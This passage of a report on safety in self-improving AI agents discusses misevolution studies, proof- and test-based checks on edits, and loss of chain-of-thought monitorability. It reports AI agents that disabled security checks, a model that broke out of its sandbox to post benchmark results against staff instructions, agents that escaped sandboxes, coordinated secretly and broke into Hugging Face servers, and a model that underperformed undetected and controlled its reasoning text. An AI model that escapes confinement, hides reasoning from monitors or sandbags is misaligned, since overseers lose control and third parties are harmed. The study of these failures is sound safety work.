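Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured the safety of agents before and after they improved themselves. They call self-improvement that leads to unintended or harmful results "misevolution". In one experiment, AFlow ran a 20-iteration search for a workflow that would score better on short programming problems. The starting workflow generated one answer with Qwen2.5-72B, and the best workflow AFlow found generated three and selected among them. The agent refused 36.3% of requests for harmful code before the search and 5.6% after it. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

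Nothing in the new workflow looks dangerous. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step favored detailed answers, and so preferred working malware to a harmless simulation of it. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If each of the three attempts refuses independently 36.3% of the time, and the selection step returns a refusal only when all three refuse, the refusal rate falls to

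0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

That is close to the measured 5.6%, although three attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent. An instruction to consider safety during selection raised refusals only to 13.1%.

Saved notes had a similar effect. A coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B wrote notes summarizing what it had learned from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. With those notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of harmful requests, down from 99.4%. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9%. Shao and colleagues also had agents write a tool for a harmless task and then gave them a similar task with a security risk. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. This result tells us less about inheritance because there is no matching figure for agents that wrote new code each time.

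These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and the workflow result comes from one search with a model that already complied with most harmful requests. They still show that a team cannot assume a design remains safe after an edit just because the edit was unrelated to safety.

Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, deliberately caused a loss of safety. They gave self-modifying coding agents a set of programming tasks that an agent could pass only by switching off a security check, which was legitimate in those tasks but dangerous elsewhere. Hyperagents, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, responded by adding a general instruction to its own prompts. On ten ordinary tasks, attempted three times each, both evolved agents switched off the check in all 30 attempts. Agents that evolved on a clean version of the tasks never did.

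The fault then passed from one generation to the next. Roesner and Kohno took one contaminated agent from each of three systems and continued its evolution on clean tasks, but the agents still wrote unsafe code in 28 to 30 of 30 attempts. A general security benchmark did not remove the fault either. Only tasks designed with knowledge of the fault helped, reducing unsafe attempts to zero in two systems and eight in the third.

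In one of the systems, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, a committee of three language-model reviewers approved the faulty instructions. In one run, the committee left them in place even after the agent proposing changes had flagged them as bad security practice. The Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to attack. Its standard instructions discourage changes aimed at particular tasks, and the attack succeeded only after the researchers rewrote one of its prompts. A team could create the same pressure by accident if its test environment fails agents for using a protection they need in deployment.

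Self-improvement does not always make agents less safe. AIDE²'s agents became less likely to exploit a score, though the search had not selected for that. *SHE* (2026) reports that a harness search aimed at safety improved on its starting harness with several different proposers. It also found that other safety frameworks could behave worse on ordinary requests when they evolved to resist more attacks. One safety property can improve while another declines, so a team has to check each one separately.

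### Proof before change

The Gödel machine relies on proofs instead of tests. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and a utility function, which measures how well things are going. Part of the program searches for proofs, and the machine rewrites itself only when it has proved that making the change now gives higher expected utility than keeping its current code and searching for something better. According to Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*, it may also replace its axioms or its utility function, but a new utility function must be provably better as judged by the old one.

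A proof that an edit raises utility does not by itself show that the edit is safe. If utility is the number of tasks completed, removing the pause before risky commands may provably increase it. Even if the utility function penalizes accidents, the machine could accept an edit that causes more of them. For example, if utility equals tasks completed minus 100 for each accident, an edit expected to add 300 completed tasks and two accidents raises expected utility by 100, so the machine would accept it. To preserve safety, the team would need a separate proof that the accident rate does not rise.

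The proof also depends on the axioms and the utility function matching what people care about. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) gives a formal result in which the true score falls because the system optimizes a proxy for it, even though the system never changes its goals.

Even with perfect axioms, an agent that relies on proof has trouble trusting a successor that reasons in the same way. Let *S* be the formal system in which the agent proves things. The agent acts only if *S* proves that the action is safe, and it is considering a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check the successor's future actions individually, because the point of a more capable successor is to find actions the agent has not thought of. The agent would need a general argument:

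1. The successor will take an action only if *S* proves that the action is safe.
2. If *S* proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes will be safe.

The argument fails at step 2 because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, *S* can prove "if *S* proves *P*, then *P* is true" only if *S* can prove *P* itself. So *S* can establish step 2 only for actions it can already prove safe one at a time. If *S* could establish the step for every statement, including 0 = 1, it could prove 0 = 1 and would be inconsistent.

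This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied it in a 2013 draft, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Tiling agents approve successors very like themselves, so the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system if the agent's own system can prove the weaker one sound. But that successor can trust only a successor with an even weaker system, so each generation can prove less than the last.

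Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares (2015) gave the name Vingean reflection to the broader aim of trusting a future self without predicting exactly what it will do. An agent that trusts its future selves without a reason has a different problem. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, it can put a task off forever because it always expects to do the task later.

Researchers have found ways around parts of the obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that reason about themselves, and presents two that remain consistent. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They also sketch conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility would keep their properties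 over time. These results concern idealized agents and are not yet useful for reasoning about a language model in a harness.

A design search can avoid the obstacle by leaving the checking to a fixed program. If people write a proof checker once, and it verifies a separate proof about each edit, nobody has to trust the edited system's reasoning. The obstacle returns if an accepted design starts approving later ones. For now, such proofs are practical only for small pieces of ordinary code. A team might prove that every command passes through the permission check, but not what commands a language model will write.

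### Testing the new design again

A team that cannot prove a property can test the new design instead. Let *p* be the chance that a design fails in one trial, for example by running a destructive command without approval. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

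(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

A run of 500 trials without a failure shows only that the failure rate is below 0.6%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

This is enough for one design but not for a search. If every unsafe design has a 5% chance of passing, a search that keeps producing unsafe designs will eventually get one accepted. The team can avoid this by dividing a single 5% error budget among all the tests it will ever run. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, it can give test number *k* the share

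*α*(*k*) = 0.05 × 6 / (π²*k*²)

The shares add up to 5% over an endless series of tests, so the chance that any unsafe design ever passes is at most 5%. Test *k* needs about ln(1/*α*(*k*))/*p* clean trials to rule out a failure rate of *p* or more. The table uses a limit of *p* = 1 in 10,000. The last column gives the chance of passing for a design with a failure rate one-tenth of the limit.

| Safety test | Share of the error budget | Clean trials needed | Chance that a design with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 passes |
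|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.04% | 35,000 | 71% |
| 2nd | 0.76% | 49,000 | 61% |
| 7th | 0.062% | 74,000 | 48% |
| 100th | 0.0003% | 127,000 | 28% |

If every design passes its test, the first needs about 35,000 clean trials and the seventh about 74,000. The count of designs has to include those that fail, because otherwise the search could submit one unsafe design after another, each tested at the same error rate, until one passed by luck.

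AIDE² accepted seven designs in its main run. Safety-testing only those seven would have taken about 415,000 trials if all had passed, or about $41,500 at ten cents a trial, the cost of a HarnessFlow task. Testing all 99 rewrites to the same standard would have taken more than 10 million trials and cost over $1 million. It therefore makes sense to run the safety test last, on designs that have already shown a real gain.

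A team that fixes the number of tests in advance can use equal shares. For at most seven tests, each would need about 49,000 clean trials, or 346,000 in total. A team that uses the shrinking shares but can run only 50,000 trials per design has to stop after the second test, because 50,000 trials would be too few for any later design to pass. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly find that the resources needed for verification and evaluation determine how far a reliable search can improve a harness's performance.

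### The statistical Gödel machine

The shrinking shares come from *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test on fresh data. The test certifies that a candidate scores higher than the incumbent on a stated measure, not that its failure rate is low, and Wu and colleagues say their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses. But the error budget works the same way. The guarantee holds only if each test is valid given everything that happened before it, and if the search cannot alter the evaluator or the record of the budget.

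Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 searches for better settings in a numerical method, with 40 rounds of proposals per search. When the searches accepted candidates after a quick screening test, 76.5% accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. With the error budget, none did, but the searches needed about nine times as many evaluations. Searches using a simpler rule, which allowed every candidate the same 5% error rate, also made no such mistakes and needed slightly fewer evaluations than those using the error budget.

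In other simulations, the budget reduced the share of searches with a mistake from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes that had no effect, and the searches ended with lower utility because they rejected more real improvements. The current version of the paper describes the original 2025 training experiments as exploratory. A newer experiment, on training an image classifier, tested only two candidates. The rule accepted the first, which gained 11.9 percentage points on fresh data, and rejected the second, whose 0.4-point gain on development data disappeared on fresh data.

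This is weak evidence that a shrinking budget helps a search find better designs. The argument for using one in safety tests is stronger, because if a test wrongly accepts a design, people may use it even though its failure rate is above the limit.

The limit should also stay fixed, because comparing every design with the original standard prevents a gradual decline in safety. A gate might instead accept any design whose safety score is no more than one point below the incumbent's. After seven acceptances, the score could be seven points lower without any edit breaking the rule. Wu and colleagues credit Jean Feng and colleagues' 2021 study of medical prediction models with analyzing this kind of decline, known as bio-creep.

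### When the trials stop being representative

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent draws from the situations in which people will use the design. An accepted edit can make that assumption false even if the tests stay the same. If the edit gives a coding agent a web browser, none of the old trials will contain a web page with hidden instructions, and 74,000 clean results will not show how the agent responds to one.

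Small differences in a task's wording can matter too. Roesner and Kohno added a task to the general security benchmark to catch the fault they were studying. The task lacked the cues that made the agents switch off the security check, so the Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved agent passed it about half the time. On ordinary tasks with those cues, the same agent wrote unsafe code in 27 of 30 attempts.

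An agent with a memory can also change after the test, even if nobody edits its harness. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent over 100 rounds. Its behavior was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed. Trials that start with an empty memory would miss this, so the team would have to test the agent with memories from realistic use, or clear its memory regularly.

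The proposer must not see the safety trials, for the same reason that it must not see the hidden performance tests. Sengupta (2026) points out in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* that most guarantees in learning theory assume that the system being updated does not produce its own data and evaluator, though a self-evolving agent may produce both.

Even a representative sample measures only the average failure rate over ordinary requests, so it offers little protection against an attacker, who can look for the one request in 10,000 that causes a failure and send it repeatedly. The team also has to recognize failures, and if a language-model judge misses a quarter of them, the first safety test needs about 47,000 clean trials instead of 35,000.

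### Limiting what an edit can affect

Software engineers use impact analysis to avoid retesting everything after a minor edit. They record which parts of a program each test result depends on. When a part changes, they trace everything that uses its output and rerun only the tests that depend on the affected parts. For a harness, the record might show that the evidence on destructive commands depends on the permission check and the code that runs commands. That evidence would still be valid after an edit to the format of a progress report that only people read.

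Impact analysis is easier if the search makes small, separate edits. *SafeEvolve* (2026) restricts each edit to one component of the harness, such as a prompt or a runtime constraint, and tests the old and new harnesses on the same tasks to attribute differences in results to the edit. It also saves each accepted edit with its evidence.

But a small edit can have a large effect. Changing the text a model reads can change anything the model does, so a prompt edit could affect every safety property that depends on the model's judgment. AFlow's workflow had no component for refusals, yet it almost eliminated them by asking for three answers and selecting one. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) makes the related point that the parts a search edits together need not match the units that matter for safety, so an analyst may have to assess several changes within one accepted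 update separately.

A team can get a more reliable answer by replaying saved trials:

1. Start the new harness on a saved trial and compare the first prompt it produces with the old one.
2. If the prompts are identical, give the harness the model's saved response instead of calling the model again.
3. Continue until the trial ends or something differs, such as a prompt, a command or a permission decision.
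4. If nothing differs, keep the old result. Otherwise, run the rest of the trial again with the real model.

Replayed trials of an earlier design count as trials of the new one if the proposer never saw them and the test environment has not changed. This is because an unchanged model behaves the same way, apart from random variation, when it receives the same input. Suppose the sixth design passed about 71,000 trials and the next edit affects 5% of them. Testing the seventh design would then take about 3,500 reruns and 3,100 new trials, instead of 74,000 new trials.

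How much testing the team can skip depends on the edit. The best candidate in the TerminalBench-2 search described earlier added a list of installed software to the first prompt, so every trial would differ from the start and the team would have to rerun them all. With a new architecture, the team can't replay any earlier trials because the weights are new, and the system's reasoning may also be harder for people to read.

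Developers can safely skip retesting a property after an edit to the harness if the harness cannot affect that property. For example, if the operating system blocks access to a folder of passwords, no change to the harness can give the agent access, as long as the block works. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent may remove safety restrictions written into its harness, and recommends keeping safeguards outside it. This approach works for access and permissions but not for refusals, which depend on how the model responds to the text the harness gives it.

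In a recursive search, an edit to the proposer may leave the current agent's behavior unchanged. The evidence about that agent would still hold, but the evidence about the search process might not. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* points out that changes to the improvement mechanism may invalidate earlier verification results.

Most of this is not yet standard practice. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists things that future harness searches still need, including enforced safety rules and held-out regression suites, which check that an edit has not broken anything that used to work.

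### MoMHa: searching for safety as well as accuracy

Instead of only checking safety after an edit, a search can make it part of the goal. Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, did this with a harness search that, like Meta-Harness, uses Claude Code as its proposer. The proposer sees separate results for accuracy, safety and the number of tokens used, along with full traces. Before a candidate runs, a program checks its code for forbidden operations, such as access to files or the network. Candidates that pass this and some cheaper trial runs compete on a joint reward:

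*R* = accuracy + safety − 0.01 × (tokens / 1,000)

In the safety tests, an agent has to judge whether a request is suitable for a particular user. For instance, it should help most people buy a bottle of tequila, but not someone who has said they have hepatitis. The safety score is the average of the share of unsafe requests the agent refuses and the share of harmless requests it helps with, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The three groups of tests covered illegal activity, physical harm and mental harm. The proposer saw 50 examples from each group, and another 50 were held out.

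Mukherjee and Tanjim searched with Claude Haiku 4.5 and then tested the harnesses on 12 models. MoMHa scored 0.781 for safety, compared with 0.569 for a search that optimized only accuracy. Its average accuracy on seven other kinds of task was also higher, at 0.539 compared with 0.478. On the safety tests, it found a harness that classifies the user's situation and then uses the result to decide whether to help.

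An agent that refuses everything would score 0.5, as would one that never refuses, so the accuracy-only score is worse than it looks. MoMHa's advantage over the accuracy-only score is far too large to be sampling noise on 150 held-out examples, but its lead over TextGrad, which improves only the prompts and scored 0.747, is about one standard error. Some of MoMHa's benefit came from safety instructions that people wrote for the proposer. Without them, its score fell to 0.716.

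The joint reward encourages improvements in safety but does not prevent losses. Because accuracy and safety have equal weight, a candidate that gains six points of accuracy and loses five of safety has a higher reward than the current design. To support applying one design's safety evidence to the next, a team would set a minimum for each safety property, reject any candidate below it, and use the joint reward only to choose among the rest. Showing that a candidate meets each minimum would also take far more evidence than MoMHa's tests provide. MoMHa's result was far from perfect, and even a perfect result on 150 examples would only limit the failure rate to about 2%.

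MoMHa's overall comparison also carries safety scores over from one kind of task to another. Mukherjee and Tanjim multiply a method's accuracy on each kind of task, including programming and database queries, by its average score on the three safety groups. They acknowledge that this rewards a method on tasks unrelated to those safety tests. A high joint score for programming therefore does not show that the programming harness refuses harmful requests. To show that, the team would have to run safety trials on that harness.

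## Architectures that are harder to monitor

A new architecture can behave as well as the old one in every test and still be harder to supervise. Developers catch many problems by monitoring the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, usually with another model. Most harness edits leave that text in place, but an architecture search can produce a model that does more of its reasoning in internal activations rather than in text. Tools built to inspect the old model's internals may not work on the new one.

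*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. Interpretability is the broader aim of understanding how a model's internal computation produces its output. A model can be monitorable without being interpretable. If it writes "I'll just hard-code the expected answer", a monitor can flag the sentence even if nobody can explain how the weights produced it.

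Monitorability also differs from good behavior, so a safety case needs evidence of both. A model that rarely misbehaves may leave no trace when it does, while if a model cheats constantly, its output may reveal the cheating every time.

### How reasoning moves out of text

A language model can do only a limited amount of reasoning in one pass through its layers. Models get around this limit by writing down intermediate results, called a chain of thought, and reading them back as input for the next step (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

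Two kinds of architecture let a model do more computation before it writes anything. A looped transformer, also described as having recurrent depth, runs a block of its layers several times, feeding the block's output back into it. A latent-reasoning model goes further by reserving a series of positions for "continuous thoughts", as *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes. At each one, the model uses the final vector from the previous position directly as its input, without turning it into a word.

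A rough measure of hidden reasoning is the number of layers that a calculation can pass through between one written token and the next. For a model with *L* layers, this is

- *L* for a standard transformer,
- *L* + (*r* − 1)*b* for a looped transformer that runs a block of *b* layers *r* times, and
- (*K* + 1)*L* for a model that uses *K* continuous thoughts before writing.

A standard model with 60 layers runs 60 layers of computation before writing each token. Running a block of 20 of those layers four times instead of once raises the figure to 120, while adding nine continuous thoughts before each token in the standard model raises it to 600. A vector can also carry far more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold up to 65,536 bits. Models probably use only a fraction of that capacity,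 but there is little pressure on them to use it in a form that people can read.

### Two candidates with the same scores

Suppose an architecture search produces two candidates. Both complete 70% of tasks, refuse the same requests and pass the same safety tests. Both also falsify a result once in 100,000 tasks, when they can't finish the work. Candidate A reasons in text, and candidate B reasons in hidden vectors.

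Behavioral tests probably won't reveal the fault, because a design that fails this rarely has about a 70% chance of passing the 35,000-trial safety test described earlier. In a million real tasks, each candidate would falsify about ten results. If a monitor that reads A's reasoning catches eight of the ten, and a monitor that sees only B's actions catches three, B's team misses seven cases, compared with two for A's team, and has much less evidence about why they happened.

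A search that rewards only performance does not favor A over B. If it also rewards efficiency, it may well choose B. Mukherjee and Tanjim's reward for MoMHa subtracts 0.01 for every 1,000 tokens. If A writes 20,000 tokens for a task and B writes 2,000, B gains 0.18, the same as it would from 18 points of accuracy. Neither this reward nor ASI-Arch's fitness score has a term for monitorability, and ASI-Arch's judge also gives credit for efficiency. The savings could be large. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

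A harness search with a token penalty could also reduce written reasoning, for instance by lowering the model's reasoning-effort setting. The team can change that setting back in a minute, but restoring readable reasoning to a new architecture could require another training run.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability from earlier models. The main tests come from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Astra performs a task, and a monitor, in this case GPT-5.6 Sol, answers a question about what Astra did. Some tests add a hint and ask whether it influenced the answer. Others ask which steps Astra took to solve a problem, or whether its output has some property, such as code that cheats on a test. The score is

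g-mean² = (share of real cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

Astra scored lower than Sol at most reasoning lengths when the monitor saw only the chain of thought, and it also scored lower when the monitor saw both reasoning and actions. It scored higher when the monitor saw only actions, but part of that gain came from a test in which both models leaked confidential figures and Astra hid them less skillfully.

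Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly so. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length, but it persisted on tests of destructive actions and one set of health questions. A safety case should not rely on the equal-length comparison, because users get whatever length the model produces at their chosen setting, and at medium effort Astra wrote much less than Sol.

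The decline also complicates OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves better. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 of Sol's. The counts would be close to these if both models misbehaved equally often but the monitor caught Astra half as reliably. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because many kinds of serious misbehavior, such as deleting data, are visible in a model's actions. But a search that measured safety by counting alerts would reward candidates for being hard to monitor.

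OpenAI also tested whether Astra could control what it wrote in its chain of thought. Each task paired an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Told to think about anything except the question, Astra described a sunlit desk and a mug, then answered correctly. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which OpenAI had published six months earlier, covered 13 models and found scores from 0.1% to 15.4%, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. The two tests used different mixes of tasks and lengths, but the change is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

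Astra can also do more without written reasoning. AISI estimated the length of the math problems that models can solve this way, measured by the time a person needs. *Astra is hard to monitor* puts Astra's result at 30 minutes, compared with the five to nine minutes its general ability would suggest. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

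These results matter for safety cases that rely on the chain of thought. Schulz (2025) proposes a case with two parts. The first is that the model lacks dangerous abilities without its chain of thought, and the second is that a monitor can detect any dangerous abilities that the chain of thought adds. Better reasoning without text weakens the first part, and better control over the text weakens the second. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text, which supports the second part for tasks that need such reasoning. However, *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that written reasoning can help with a harmful task without revealing the task's purpose, just as a plotter can write down train times in a notebook that the secret police will read.

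Most of these measurements come from OpenAI, which has reasons both to investigate the problem and to play it down. AISI's pre-release testing also indicates that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. According to thezvi, six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI for the outside assessment described earlier and publish a report that covers detectability.

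### Whether the architecture was responsible

The Information, a technology news site, reported in September that Astra uses recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. On the measure above, that is much closer to a model with a modest loop than to one with hundreds of continuous thoughts. Several of the safety experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique.

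OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) attributes it to several other changes: models' reasoning is now mixed with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, models are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them more capable without written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes that general progress is enough to explain the decline in monitorability, because the decline was larger than earlier trends suggested and nobody seems to have predicted it.

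A later study makes it harder to rule out architecture as a general factor in monitorability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some architectural changes and lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) improve a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

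The perplexity result matters for architecture search because ASI-Arch's fitness score rewards lower average prediction error, and perplexity is the exponential of that error. A search could therefore make models harder to monitor just by achieving its stated goal, even if it never invents a loop or a continuous thought. Comparing Astra with its predecessor can't establish the size of this effect, because the two differ in data and training as well as architecture. To measure it, a team would have to train the old and new architectures on the same data in the same way and compare them.

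### Moving monitoring tools to a new architecture

If a model stops writing down its reasoning, developers can try to read its internal state. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes an OpenAI monitoring system that already does some of this. Its first layer uses activation probes, which are small classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal numbers. Other models then review the model's reasoning and tool use.

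A linear probe takes the vector *h* at some layer and computes

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

The team learns *w* and *b* from examples of good and bad behavior, and the probe raises an alert if the score is high enough. Suppose a new model stores the same information along different directions, so that its vector is *Qh*, where *Q* is a rotation. The old probe then computes *w* · *Qh*. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 1.6%, so the old probe would detect almost none of the signal.

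A team could estimate *Q* by running both models on the same ordinary text, but would then need to show that the match also holds during misbehavior. If the new model uses continuous thoughts, there may be nothing to match, because it passes vectors where the old model wrote words. A monitor that reads English should transfer much more easily if the new model still reasons in English.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes several tools built specifically for latent-reasoning models. Ramjee (2026) planted a hidden fault in a latent-reasoning model and found that probes could detect the misaligned reasoning even when the output looked fine. Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder alongside a latent-reasoning model to turn each hidden step into text. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) partly recovered the intermediate steps in two latent models, using a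 method that works only for mathematics. Hidden reasoning can therefore sometimes be read. But each tool was designed for the models it reads, so its success is weak evidence that a probe built for one architecture would work on another.

A plausible interpretation of hidden vectors can also be wrong. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found that patterns earlier work had treated as signs of latent reasoning could appear in comparable models with no recurrence, and even in untrained models with positions set aside for thoughts. Some latent thoughts barely influenced the answer. A better test is to change a vector and check whether the output changes as the interpretation predicts. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* uses such interventions.

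### Three rules for the search

A team could ban certain kinds of architecture, require a minimum monitorability score, or require working replacement tools before it accepts a design that hides more reasoning.

A ban is the easiest option to enforce. ASI-Arch already checks each candidate's code for faults before training, and the same program could count the layers between written tokens. A ban on all recurrence would exclude DeltaNet, ASI-Arch's own baseline, which updates a memory as it moves through the text, so a limit on hidden depth would be more precise. Like the safety limits described earlier, this limit should stay fixed instead of rising with each accepted design. Even with such a limit, a permitted architecture may become harder to monitor as it becomes more capable, which OpenAI believes happened with Astra.

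A minimum score measures the property the team cares about, but only in a model that can reason, so the team could apply it only to the few designs it trains at a larger scale. The team would need a separate minimum for each kind of misbehavior, as with other safety properties.

The tests would also have to be larger. OpenAI leaves out some results with fewer than three real cases of the behavior, but a monitor that catches three out of three could still have a true catch rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. To show a rate of at least 90% with the same confidence, a monitor would have to catch 29 out of 29. OpenAI has said it will not accept further degradation beyond a limit, but it has not yet said what the limit is.

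Requiring replacement tools would leave the search free to use latent reasoning if the team can monitor it by other means. A reasonable test would go as follows:

1. Train copies of the new architecture with several kinds of planted fault.
2. Build the tool using some kinds of fault, and test it on the others.
3. Run it on an untrained model and on a copy without planted faults, to see how often it raises false alarms.
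4. Change the internal states it flags, and check that the behavior changes as expected.
5. Compare its catch rate with that of a text monitor on the old architecture, using the same faults.

This is expensive, so it makes sense for a design with a large advantage but not for hundreds of small candidates. Planted faults may also be easier to find than ones that arise in training.

The rules work best together. The team can apply a depth limit to every candidate, because checking it takes almost no compute, and a minimum score to the larger models it trains later. A design that exceeds the depth limit or misses the minimum score would need replacement tools that pass the test above.

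### Unfaithful reasoning, gamed scores and lost performance

All this assumes that readable reasoning is worth protecting, even though it often omits what influenced a model's answer. NDTV's *AI Models Hiding What They Think From Users?* reports that in an Anthropic study, Claude mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 only 39%.

*Think Fast* (2026) notes that even unfaithful reasoning may allow monitoring, and *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that faithfulness and monitorability each need their own evidence. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) found that reading the chain of thought could catch reward hacking far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone. If a model reveals a bad habit 25%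 of the time, independently in each case, it has a 94% chance of doing so at least once in ten cases. That helps a team discover the habit but not stop a particular act, and the calculation fails if the model omits the same thing every time.

A better objection to using a monitorability score as a goal is that rewarding readable reasoning could lead the search to designs that write reassuring text while doing their actual reasoning elsewhere. OpenAI avoids grading the chain of thought for a similar reason, according to Pachocki. A pass-or-fail test on hidden cases puts less pressure on the search than a reward for every extra point, but a long search could still find designs that pass without being easy to monitor.

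One check is to switch off a candidate's written reasoning. If the candidate solves hard problems just as well without it, it does not rely much on that text. A model could evade this check by deliberately doing worse when the reasoning is off, and OpenAI found that Astra can underperform undetected when instructed to. The depth limit is harder to game because the team calculates it from the code instead of from the model's behavior.

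If a looped design needs half the computing power for the same results, a developer that refuses it pays twice as much for computing, or ten times as much at the top of Kahn's range. Hidden reasoning is also commercially attractive because competitors cannot copy it to train their own models. A small loop might capture some of the savings while leaving most of the reasoning in text. Paying more for a chain of thought seems justified for a model that can break into other companies' systems, but probably not for a small model that sorts photographs.

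A company that accepts this disadvantage could lose business to one that doesn't. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has called for an industry-wide standard with detailed technical specifications. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), written by researchers from several competing laboratories, had already warned that the opportunity to read models' reasoning could easily be lost. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the paper also asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and under the European Union's code of practice they file this information with the EU's AI Office.

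## Confining the search while it runs

A design search has to run code that nobody has approved yet. Confinement limits what the proposer and its candidates can reach outside the search, including networks, passwords, other programs, computing power and money. A confined candidate might delete every file in its own test environment, but it could not log in to the company's servers or rent more computers.

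Confinement can fail while the evaluation stays intact. OpenAI once gave a persistent internal model a public benchmark, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, got out and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

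In Wahi's contract tests, by contrast, agents got the expected answers without having to leave the test environment. They copied them from old files in their own workspace, which made their scores worthless.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and did not intend to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

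The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package server that could reach the internet. Many sandboxes used the same server, so agents that were supposed to work alone could leave messages for one another.

OpenAI's technical report describes several missed warnings. In May, during training, agents that could not download files they needed for their tasks began leaving notes on the server and found a way through it to the internet. An internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After the server crashed on 4 July, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and resumed testing on 7 July.

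By the next day agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. They found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed publicly, and on 11 July they began running code on the company's servers. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several clusters of machines. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories before the intrusion ended on 13 July.

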